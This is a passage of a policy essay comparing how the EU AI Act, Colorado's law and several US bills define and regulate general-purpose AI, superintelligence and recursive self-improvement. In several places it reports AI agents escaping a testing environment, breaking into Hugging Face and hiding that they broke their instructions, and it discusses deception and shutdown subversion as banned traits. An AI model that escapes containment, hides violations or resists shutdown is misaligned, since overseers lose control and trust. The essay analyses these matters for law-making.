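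Fieldfisher thought these duties were so demanding that OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market immediately. Microsoft's *Trilogue recommendations* (2023) asked lawmakers to limit design requirements to "factors within the control of the model provider". It also opposed requiring outside experts during development, because there were few qualified auditors and no agreed definition of one. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels economics institute Bruegel, called the duties a positive step but objected to imposing all of them on every provider regardless of size, because that could entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which already had a considerable lead.

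By the end of November 2023, Spain, as chair, had to combine the two positions. Its note, *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the European Union, 2023), observed that the governments and Parliament had targeted different parts of the supply chain for the same reasons. The attached draft set light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with "systemic risk", but it required every provider to evaluate its model. The final Act requires this only for models with systemic risk. A draft of 6 December, *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), added "significant generality" to the definition and reduced the duties on open-source models.

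### The structure of the final Act

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model using tests of generality and range of tasks. *Top 10 impacts EU AI Act obligations general purpose models* quotes the definition in full. *Recital 97* of the Act makes clear that the definition excludes models a company uses only for research before release.

The Act treats models and systems separately. A chatbot is a system, and the duties attached to it depend on its use, as with any other software. The language model inside the chatbot is a general-purpose model, and its provider has duties whatever the use. The Act therefore keeps the Commission's original method for systems and adds a second method for the models inside them.

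Every provider of a general-purpose model has basic duties, and providers of models that pose systemic risk have additional ones. Systemic risk means the risk of serious harm across the EU from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model falls into this category if its capabilities are advanced enough, which the Act presumes above a compute threshold, or if the Commission decides that it does. The table below follows Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the articles as they stood in July 2026.

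| Duty of the model's provider | Most general-purpose models | Free and open-source models | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
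| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Adequate cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

An open-source model with systemic risk gets no relief. Adversarial testing, in the fifth row, means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

The hiring firm is again the provider of a high-risk system, and has to assess and test its hiring tool. The model company has to describe what its model can and cannot do, so that the firm can comply. But it does not have to check the model for bias against job applicants, unless the bias is so widespread and serious that it counts as a systemic risk. If the fault lies in the training data, the firm will have better documents than it would have had under Slovenia's text, but it will still have to find the fault itself. France's version would have required more of the model company here,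 but the final Act replaced that protection with duties that are easier to carry out.

### Application and enforcement in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission adopted guidelines on their scope two weeks earlier (DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025), but it could not enforce the duties until a year after they took effect. A voluntary code of practice lets companies show in the meantime how they comply. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

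Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) describes technical discussions as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they fail.

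The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk also describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other civil-society groups urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. This suggests that the Commission had not yet gone much beyond asking questions.

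The signatories also complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about their own models, and in their letter they ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Staffing limits how much checking is possible. Soares reports that the AI Office employs 145 people, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget.

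The EU also amended the Act in July 2026, through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the amended articles still contain every model duty in the table. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, finds that the regulation rolled back nothing already in force. The main delay was to the rules for high-risk systems. *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the hiring tool, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

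The Omnibus did change who supervises some products. The AI Office now has exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. If the model company sold a hiring tool, the AI Office would normally supervise both the tool and the model. National authorities still supervise the small firm's tool, and many countries are behind schedule. By March 2026, only eight had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance, which was due in August 2025, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

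For now, the model company has enforceable duties, but the hiring firm's high-risk duties have not begun. If the model company gives the firm poor documentation, the firm can already complain to the AI Office through a channel for companies that build on others' models. Under Article 52a, the model company would have owed the firm nothing, so the firm would have had no grounds for a complaint.

### Why general models may need their own rules

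Supporters of a separate category can start from the principle, which Bitkom and Microsoft also accepted, that duties should fall on whoever can meet them. Only the model company knows what was in the training data, which tests the model failed, and what changed in the latest version, while the hiring firm knows how recruiters use the rankings. A law that assigns every duty to one of the two companies therefore requires that company to do work it cannot do. Slovenia's drafters were right that a model company has little influence over a finished hiring tool, but they overlooked how little influence the hiring firm has over the model.

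A separate category also makes it possible to fix a fault before it spreads. Suppose that 1,000 firms build products on one model, and that each would have to spend €20,000 looking for the same security flaw. Together they would spend €20 million, and most could only test the model from outside. The company that makes the model can look once, with full access, and its repair reaches every product that uses the updated model. Bruegel's worry about small developers applies less to the final Act than to Parliament's text, because the expensive duties now apply only to models with systemic risk.

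Some harms involve no downstream product. In July 2026 an AI agent powered by two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Gao, the agent had escaped from a testing environment. No customer, such as a hiring firm or hospital, had chosen a high-risk purpose for it, so a law that assigns duties by purpose would have had nobody downstream to hold responsible. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models makes the company that built the models responsible for dealing with such risks, but it did not ensure that the authorities heard about the break-in promptly. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company's blog post.

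It is still hard to judge BusinessEurope's prediction that Europe would lose access to useful systems. Most of the large model companies signed the code of practice, which they would have had little reason to do if they planned to leave. But the prediction was about high-risk uses, and the rules for those have not yet taken effect. The business groups' question about costs and contracts is also narrower than the question of whether it makes sense to regulate models at all, given that people are harmed by particular uses.

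### A category for one generation of technology?

Critics can fairly object that the EU designed its category around the language models of 2023. Under one recital, quoted in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". Self-supervision is the fill-in-the-gap training behind today's language models. Another recital gives large generative models as the typical example.

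The drafting history supports the objection. In 2021 and 2022, Slovenia and France explained general-purpose systems by listing image recognition, speech recognition and translation, all familiar products at the time. A year later, Parliament called foundation models "a recent development". Each draft described the technology of its own year, so lawmakers in 2030 may find the 2024 definition just as dated.

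However, the wording of the final definition depends much less on any technique. It covers models "including where" they learned by self-supervision, so that method is only an example, and the test is generality and range of tasks. The final definition depends on what the model can do, whereas France's depended on the functions a provider intended. A model trained in an entirely new way would qualify if it could competently perform a wide enough range of tasks. The Commission can also change the compute threshold, the benchmarks and the required documentation without a new law, and can place an individual model in the systemic-risk group.

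This reply works well for future models trained differently, but it is weaker for systems whose abilities come from a combination of parts. A developer might connect dozens of specialised models that together handle most office work. The combined system could be as capable as a general-purpose model, yet perhaps no single model in it would meet the definition, and the Commission cannot use its updating powers to change the definition itself. The system would then face only the rules for its particular uses, as it would have under the 2021 proposal.

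## The case for regulating uses or companies instead of kinds of AI

A hiring tool that wrongly rejects a job applicant does the same harm whether it combines a dozen specialised models or runs on one general model. Some scholars conclude that a law should not depend on how general a system is. They would attach duties to particular uses or risks, or to the companies that develop the most advanced AI.

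Wang and colleagues argue in detail for regulating uses. They think general-purpose AI is a poor category to regulate in itself, but they still want lawmakers to understand how it differs from task-specific AI, because rules designed for one often fail when applied to the other.

### Why general models make a poor target

Programs that score loan applicants and programs that screen tenants both help someone make a decision about a person, and both can discriminate or leave that person without an explanation. Lawmakers can therefore write common rules for them, such as a right to notice. General-purpose AI has no such common job. The same model may write a children's story that is unsuitable for a child, invent a court case in a legal brief, or leave a security flaw in software.

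A single rule for all these uses would have to leave out the details that make each of them risky. It would mostly cover technical features, such as the size of the model, which has little to do with whether a story suits a child. Wang and colleagues therefore expect rules aimed at general models to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

General models are also harder to test. The developer of a loan-scoring program can keep some old loans out of the training data, use the program to predict which borrowers defaulted, and compare the predictions with what happened. Anyone with the same data can repeat the test. A general model has no single task, so evaluators use sample questions, often multiple-choice, that may be little like the work people give it. Customers then change its behaviour with their own instructions or by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data). Wang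 and colleagues criticise California's SB 1047 on these grounds. The bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm, although much depends on how people later use it.

The legal questions also differ. General models raise issues of copyright, defamation, voice-cloning fraud, and help with biological weapons, none of which was a major concern with loan-scoring programs. Each subject has its own law and experts. Copyright lawyers argue about how closely a new work resembles an old one, while biosecurity officials restrict dangerous materials before anyone misuses them. A single AI statute could easily impose one field's methods on another.

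The remaining difference between narrow and general systems is in who can be held responsible for harm. A bank and its supplier often build a loan-scoring program together, so both know what it is for. The developer of a general model cannot foresee many of its uses, and courts usually limit liability to harm that a defendant could foresee. For example, they do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by phone. Fine-tuning also makes it slow and expensive to work out who caused a fault, because it changes the model that the developer supplied. American courts normally hold the supplier of a component liable only if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. To apply that rule, a court must be able to tell the component from the rest of the product.

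Wang and colleagues do not want to excuse model companies, and they point out that a few of these companies control the models, data and computing power everyone else relies on. This weakens their case against rules for general models, because it is also a reason to give those companies duties of their own. The EU's basic duties for such models mostly concern documents, which makes them shallow in Wang and colleagues' sense, but a small firm that builds a hiring tool needs those documents.

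New York's A6453-B and New Mexico's HB 60 each define one kind of AI but impose duties suited to another. HB 60 requires developers to disclose the "sources or owners of the datasets". A bank that trained a credit model on its own loan records could do so in one line. The developer of a language model trained on much of the web might have to name millions of owners, and the list would not help anybody understand why a chatbot gave a particular answer. Separate definitions for the two kinds of AI would improve both bills, so they don't prove that lawmakers should stop distinguishing between them. The bills are better evidence that lawmakers should decide which harm a rule should address before choosing a definition.

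### What Wang and colleagues recommend

They mainly recommend regulating what AI systems do and what results from it, whatever the technology. Rules tied to a technique give companies a reason to switch techniques. The EU's rules on genetically modified crops, for example, target plants altered with recombinant DNA. According to Wang and colleagues, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which gave them commercially desirable crops outside the rules, possibly with equal or greater risks. An AI developer could likewise try to build an equally capable model that stays below a compute threshold.

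They would allow rules based on technical properties only as a last resort, when all three of these conditions are met. Rules about uses must be impractical for the risk in question. The risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. The benefits of the rule must outweigh its harms. One candidate is requiring image generators to block intimate images of real people. Criminal penalties and takedown orders apply only after somebody has made the image, and by then it may have spread too far to remove.

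They also advise regulators to look beyond AI to every step between a bad intention and the harm. To use a biological weapon, an attacker needs an idea, the genetic data for a pathogen, the materials and laboratory to make it, and a way to release it. Regulators should work out which obstacles stop people at each step, which existing rules rely on those obstacles, and whether AI removes them. A chatbot may supply knowledge that once took years of training, which weakens any rule that depends on keeping methods secret. It cannot supply physical materials, so controls on those still work unless the chatbot finds a recipe that doesn't need the controlled materials.

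### Defining the scope by risk

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, reaches a similar conclusion by setting six requirements for a legal definition. It should cover neither too much nor too little, and it should be precise, understandable, easy to apply with the information people usually have, and flexible enough to outlast changes in technology. Schuett found that existing definitions of AI clearly met only the last requirement. Many of them, for instance, compare machines with human intelligence, and experts disagree about what human intelligence is.

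Schuett advises lawmakers to drop the term "AI" from the scope clause and describe the source of the risk instead. The risk may come from how developers make a system, what people use it for, or what it can do. Lawmakers can combine these, as in Schuett's example of a regulation for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". A court could apply that clause without deciding what intelligence is. But because the clause names a training method, it would miss police facial recognition systems trained another way.

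The Commission's 2021 proposal was close to what Schuett had in mind. In a later version of the paper, he calls the proposal's definition of AI an "empty shell", because its lists of techniques and high-risk uses determined what it covered. But general-purpose systems did not fit on the list of uses. Schuett suggested adding capabilities to the draft, which might have narrowed this gap.

Schuett thinks a list of uses would be less helpful for systems as capable as people, and he doubts that anyone can define generality precisely enough for a statute. He suggests regulating abilities that could lead to such systems, including recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". This definition does badly on his own requirements because it covers a fraud detector that keeps learning and may not cover a company whose models design their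 successors.

### Where use-based laws draw a line

A law about uses has to specify how much a system must contribute to a decision before duties apply. HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators considered, set this threshold very low. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that the bill's definition of a decision covered anything that could materially affect a person's access to a job or service. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed a risk management plan and an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

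EU legislators dealt with this problem in Article 6(3) of the AI Act, which exempts systems in high-risk fields that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" (European Commission, *Article 6*). According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system qualifies if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepares for an assessment.

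Colorado's 2024 AI law, which also gave relief for narrow procedural tasks, never took effect. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. It covers automated technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as a person's job, home, credit, health care or public benefits. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps the relief for "narrow procedural tasks" if they neither produce an inference about a consumer nor materially influence the decision.

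In both laws, "narrow" describes the task, not the system. A very capable general model can do a narrow task, and a simple program can make a decision that changes someone's life. Colorado's legislators still took some account of the technology. They excluded spreadsheets that need human analysis, but only if the spreadsheets do not use machine learning or large language models.

### A general model that only sorts the post

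A public benefits office might use a general language model to sort incoming letters into folders for new claims, medical evidence, appeals and changes of address. A caseworker would then read the letters and decide each claim.

Deciding who qualifies for benefits is a high-risk use in the EU. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain when the exemption applies. Their examples of a narrow procedural task include classifying documents, according to the law firm Freshfields. The sorting tool would therefore probably be exempt, however capable its model. Its provider would still have to assess the tool and document the result before anyone used it, as Hogan Lovells, another law firm, explains.

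The answer is less clear if the office pastes its letters into a general chatbot. The exemption depends on what the provider intends a system to do, and the provider of a chatbot intends it to do almost anything. Under the European Commission's draft, a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The office would be safer with a separate tool that only sorts letters. How general a system is can therefore affect how the law treats it, even when the rules are about uses.

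If the office added a fifth folder for claims that look likely to fail, the model would still be sorting letters, but putting a letter in that folder would be a prediction about a person, and the exemption would no longer apply. By changing the tool's purpose, the office could also take on the provider's duties. The tool would also lose its exemption if the office kept the original four folders but connected them to a second program that ranked claims. Cuatrecasas notes that the exemptions do not cover a tool that is part of a larger system whose combined outputs materially influence an individual decision.

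Colorado's law gives similar results. It excludes a tool that an individual uses solely to organise, route or summarise information for human review. But it also lists "classifying" as a way technology can materially influence a decision, and sorting letters is a kind of classifying. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) would reduce this tension by presuming influence only where an output is about the person concerned, either reaches the decision-maker or screens what the decision-maker sees, and is consistent with the decision.

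| What the model does | EU draft guidelines | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Files letters by type | Probably exempt as a procedural task | Probably excluded as routing |
| Summarises letters for the caseworker | Probably exempt as preparation | Excluded if it does nothing else |
| Marks claims that are likely to fail | High-risk | Covered if the mark materially influences the decision |

Mistakes are harder to deal with. If the model files a doctor's letter under changes of address, the caseworker may never see it, and the claimant may lose the benefit. The sorting would then have caused the loss without predicting anything about anyone. Colorado's attorney general has proposed two alternative tests for whether an output affected a decision enough to count. Under one, it counts unless its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental, so the misfiling would arguably count. Under the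 other, it must be a substantial factor, so the rest of the file could outweigh it. The claimant may not benefit from either test, because the proposal first exempts tools that only route information from the law.

These details may still change. The Commission plans to adopt its final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*. In Colorado, business groups have asked the attorney general to revisit the proposed rules, partly because the rules would give companies little time to comply, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports.

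### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by regulating the large companies that develop the most advanced, or "frontier", AI. They leave narrow systems, such as insurance-claims software, to other rules.

Supporters of regulating companies compare AI developers with banks rather than drug makers. Regulators approve a drug as a product because a pill does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. In AI, a foreign state might steal a developer's secret training method, or a disloyal employee might sabotage its safety systems. The developer might also combine a capable AI agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge with a weaker model that has it. Regulators who examine one model at a time could miss all three risks.

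Regulating the company also avoids disputes over what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models, so a law that required a report on each new model would need to specify how large a change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in the systems it is training, storing or running.

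Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on certain AI research. It has to define that research, and it does so by requiring an aim of enabling a model "to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks" at or above typical human ability, so it still relies on a line between narrow and general AI. A company that spends $2 billion a year on self-driving cars would fall outside the law if its models could only drive. The line matters less here than in a law about models, because few companies would be near it. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States.

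A developer could try to divide its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this, such as the tests for common control in banking law, and with so few companies involved, evasion would be easy to notice.

The executive branch is now considering a version of this idea. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. A developer could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers, as an example of regulation that keeps pace with an industry.

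### Harm before anyone uses the system

A law that regulates uses of AI covers little of what happens before somebody uses the system. But a model may learn to deceive its developers during training, and in 2026 models escaped from the environments where developers were testing them. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that even after release, users can rarely detect a dangerous tendency that a model acquired in training, though it may harm them.

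Wang and colleagues can answer with their own exception for technical rules. They accept that officials cannot wait for a catastrophe such as the loss of control over advanced AI. This answer is reasonable, but it gives up part of their original position, because somebody has to decide which models are dangerous enough for the exception, and that decision will depend on how developers build a model or what it can do. Their advice to protect the other steps towards a harm also works better against a bioterrorist, who still needs a laboratory, than against a model that breaks into computers, which may need only a network connection.

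A lawmaker could instead treat training and testing as uses and regulate them directly. But students train models too, so the law would need a threshold to exempt them.

Schuett's approach can rely on capabilities, which a model has before any customer uses it. For example, a rule could apply as soon as a system can make decisions without human involvement. But regulators would need to know what a model can do while it is still learning, when Ball and Ramakrishnan think its abilities are hardest to establish. They add that a rule triggered by a dangerous ability gives the developer a reason not to look for that ability.

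Ball and Ramakrishnan have the best answer to the objection, because a company above their spending threshold would have duties from the first day of training, without anyone needing to identify a use or measure a capability first. But they leave open what those duties should be. The options run from publishing information about tests to the licences and continuous inspections that nuclear plants face. With the lightest duties, officials might learn that a model had escaped without being able to prevent the escape.

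Their approach also depends on dangerous AI staying expensive. If much smaller companies could build models that help people make biological weapons, most of those companies would fall below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have a very good answer to this.

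## The case for banning superintelligence or self-improvement by name

A ban on a kind of AI would apply equally to a ten-person start-up and a company that spends $1 billion a year, so it would cover the small developers that a spending threshold misses. It would also reverse the approach of Vought, who called strong AI theoretical and left it out of his draft. Supporters of a ban want lawmakers to name the most capable systems before anyone builds one.

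### Naming superintelligence without banning it

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 defines artificial superintelligence as a system that has autonomy, at least human-level skill across most domains, and the potential to modify itself in ways that might get around human control. Because the last condition requires only potential, an AI agent that can access its own weights and the computers that run it might meet that condition even if it never modified itself. A developer could perhaps take such an agent outside the definition by removing that access.

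The U.S. Senate bill defines superintelligence but does not ban it. According to a summary of the bill, the Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, and developers above the compute threshold would have to take part. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the Secretary would also have to propose ways of preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", and recommend a permanent framework within 360 days of enactment. If there were signs from the tests that a superintelligent system was close, Congress would probably have to pass a second law to stop it.

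The idea of federal testing has spread. A summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn describes an Energy Department programme with the same name, as one part of a much wider technology proposal. Representative Brad Sherman's bill is nearly the reverse of Vought's draft. It leaves aside AI "as a tool in human hands" and deals with the possibility that AI becomes a "creature" with its own objectives, according to his office's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*. Sherman complains that almost nobody researches how to prevent this.

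### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing their bill on 3 September 2026 and introducing it on 23 September. The September 3 summary covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks. Under the introduced text, a system must exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. A system that only equals people no longer qualifies, so the skill threshold is now higher than Hawley and Blumenthal's. But Sanders and Casar's definition does not also require autonomy or self-modification.

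A system can instead qualify by being able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. In the earlier summary, Sanders and Casar counted "undermining the U.S. government" as a form of disempowerment. That test would have been much easier to meet, since a good hacking tool might undermine a government without endangering humanity.

The bill also bans systems that fall well short of superintelligence, through a list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". A precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Del Schlangen's November 2026 article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, the first on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*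 (2026) lists three more: the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The sixth may be the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the sponsors promised to ban when they announced the bill.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one such trait, and deployment would include use inside the developer's own organisation.

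Separately, the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligent system.

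Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, explains this as dissolution by a court. The sponsors compare these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Both reckless and intentional violations would be crimes.

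No published account of the bill mentions an exemption for research or for narrow AI. Research would need an explicit exemption, because the ban covers development, possession and internal use. Most narrow AI does not need one, because a program that only translates, for example, cannot outperform people in most domains, and few specialised programs use anything near 10^25 operations. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about possible "medical breakthroughs".

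But the precursor traits do not require breadth. Suppose a laboratory has a program that designs viruses to carry genes into diseased cells. If the program could also help someone design a more infectious virus, it would have a banned trait even if it could do nothing else. Ganglani goes further, saying that a narrow model able to design a pathogen would arguably count as superintelligence itself. That seems wrong under the wording as introduced, because a system that designs a pathogen still cannot plan and carry out an attack on humanity.

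### Would the models of late 2026 qualify?

Ganglani thinks no model on the market meets the definition, since the best ones still fail tasks that "a competent intern handles". But the definition requires only that a system beat people in most domains, so a system could meet it and still fail some of an intern's tasks. The strongest models already outperform most people at mathematics, programming and much written analysis.

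A prosecutor could point to those strengths. The developer's lawyers would answer that the model is unreliable over long projects and that specialists still do better in many fields. The best models at least arguably qualify if the comparison is with an average person, but probably not if they have to beat specialists in most fields.

The alternative test, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, gives a clearer result, because nobody has shown that any current model can do this. But nobody can test for it directly, so an official would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as breaking into computers or avoiding detection. Several of the precursor traits are such abilities, and current models already have some of them. For example, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face acknowledged to one another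 that they were violating their instructions, and tried to hide it.

| Precursor trait | Evidence by late 2026 | Do current models have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | An outside evaluator credits AI with much of one developer's faster progress | Probably |
| Gets around restrictions to hack computers | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes |
| Deceives humans | The same agents tried to hide their cheating | Yes |
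| Helps to design weapons of mass destruction | The sponsors cite new viruses created with AI | Depends on how much help counts |
| Modifies its own functions | Agents can rewrite their own instructions and tools, though rarely their weights | Depends on the meaning of "functions" |

Reason reports that Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, AI alone raised the pace by more than 50%.

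Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but notes that a system can also qualify by automating research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. He concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw AI that leading developers already have.

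On a narrower reading, to "automate" the process of research could mean automating all of it, from choosing a question to training the next model, and people still do part of that work. A court might prefer this reading in a criminal case. But it would not affect the hacking or deception traits, and one trait is enough for a violation.

Neither sponsor appears to have answered Schlangen directly. Casar had said two months earlier that the bill would not pause all AI, but that assurance concerns the pause, which has a compute threshold. The precursor ban has no threshold, as Schlangen and Roll Call describe it. Supporters could accept Schlangen's conclusion, because they want to stop developers from using some of today's models as they are. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer could keep a model after removing them.

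That might work for hacking, where a developer can train a model to refuse and put filters around it. It would be much harder for AI research, because a model that writes excellent software for a bank can also write it for training models, and a developer could hardly remove one skill and keep the other.

### Systems that people could "easily" modify

The September 3 summary also covered a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" superhuman capabilities, which would extend the ban to systems that do not yet have them. News accounts of the introduced bill do not mention the phrase, so the sponsors may have dropped it.

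Wording like this is useful because a developer might train a model that outperforms people in most fields, then instruct it to answer only questions about train times. Without the phrase, the developer could argue that the product exhibits no such capabilities, even though anyone who obtained the model could delete the instruction in seconds. The phrase would also cover a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, if a little further training would undo the refusals.

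But how easy a model is to modify depends on who is modifying it. A change that takes a leading laboratory an afternoon may be impossible for a hospital that runs the same model. Ease also depends on what people know. Suppose a developer releases a model in March, and in June an outsider publishes a cheap way to connect many copies so that together they beat human teams at most tasks. The model has not changed since March, but it has become easy to modify, so the developer could now be deploying a banned system. If the ban on possession used the same wording, everybody who had downloaded the model could be violating it too.

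A drafter could reduce this uncertainty by naming particular modifications, such as removing instructions, adding tools or spending up to a fixed sum on further training. Developers could then test for each one before release, but not for methods that nobody had invented yet.

### What would a ban on self-improvement forbid?

In November 2026 Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican support, according to Reason. The broader bill, by contrast, faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

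When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the broader bill. That bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. The closest it comes to a definition is the precursor trait about a model's capacity to automate or accelerate research. A developer would break the rule by having a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, even if it used the model only to answer customers' letters.

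A law about self-improvement could instead forbid conduct, but it would have to specify which conduct. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Ganglani points out that even an automated search for good training settings is a weak form of self-improvement, and developers have used such searches for years. The two columns below show how different possible rules would apply to ordinary and less ordinary laboratory work.

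| What happens in the laboratory | Ban on using AI to greatly speed up AI research | Ban on improvement without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer asks AI to write training code and reviews the result | Forbidden if the overall gain in speed is large | Allowed |
| A program tries thousands of training settings overnight | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI agents design and run experiments, and researchers choose the next model | Forbidden | Allowed |
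| AI agents train a successor and put it to work themselves | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A ban on large gains in speed would require leading developers to give up the way they now work. It would also need a measure of how much AI contributes. In comments on a different policy framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that recursive self-improvement and loss of control have no agreed evaluation methods. The framework would have a federal centre develop them later, with the companies it would be measuring. METR's estimate shows that outsiders can produce a figure, but a criminal court would want a more settled method.

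A rule requiring human approval is easier to write, but also easier to satisfy without real oversight. If AI agents propose 2,000 changes a day, one employee could approve them all in a morning and meet the requirement without understanding any of them. Lawmakers would have to say how much a reviewer must know, and perhaps limit how many changes one person can approve.

Representative Ro Khanna is planning a bill that combines a ban with licensing. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that it would forbid recursive self-improvement and bar a model from altering its main goals or the controls that contain it and shut it down. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. The agency would license training, and independent auditors inside each leading laboratory would report to it. Khanna drew on talks with the AI safety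 nonprofits METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research.

Khanna's criminal penalties would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and to people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. An engineer knows whether she has switched off a log, but she may have no idea whether her model has a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Khanna's wording on self-improvement could be as hard to apply as Casar's, but under Khanna's plan an agency could decide doubtful cases in advance.

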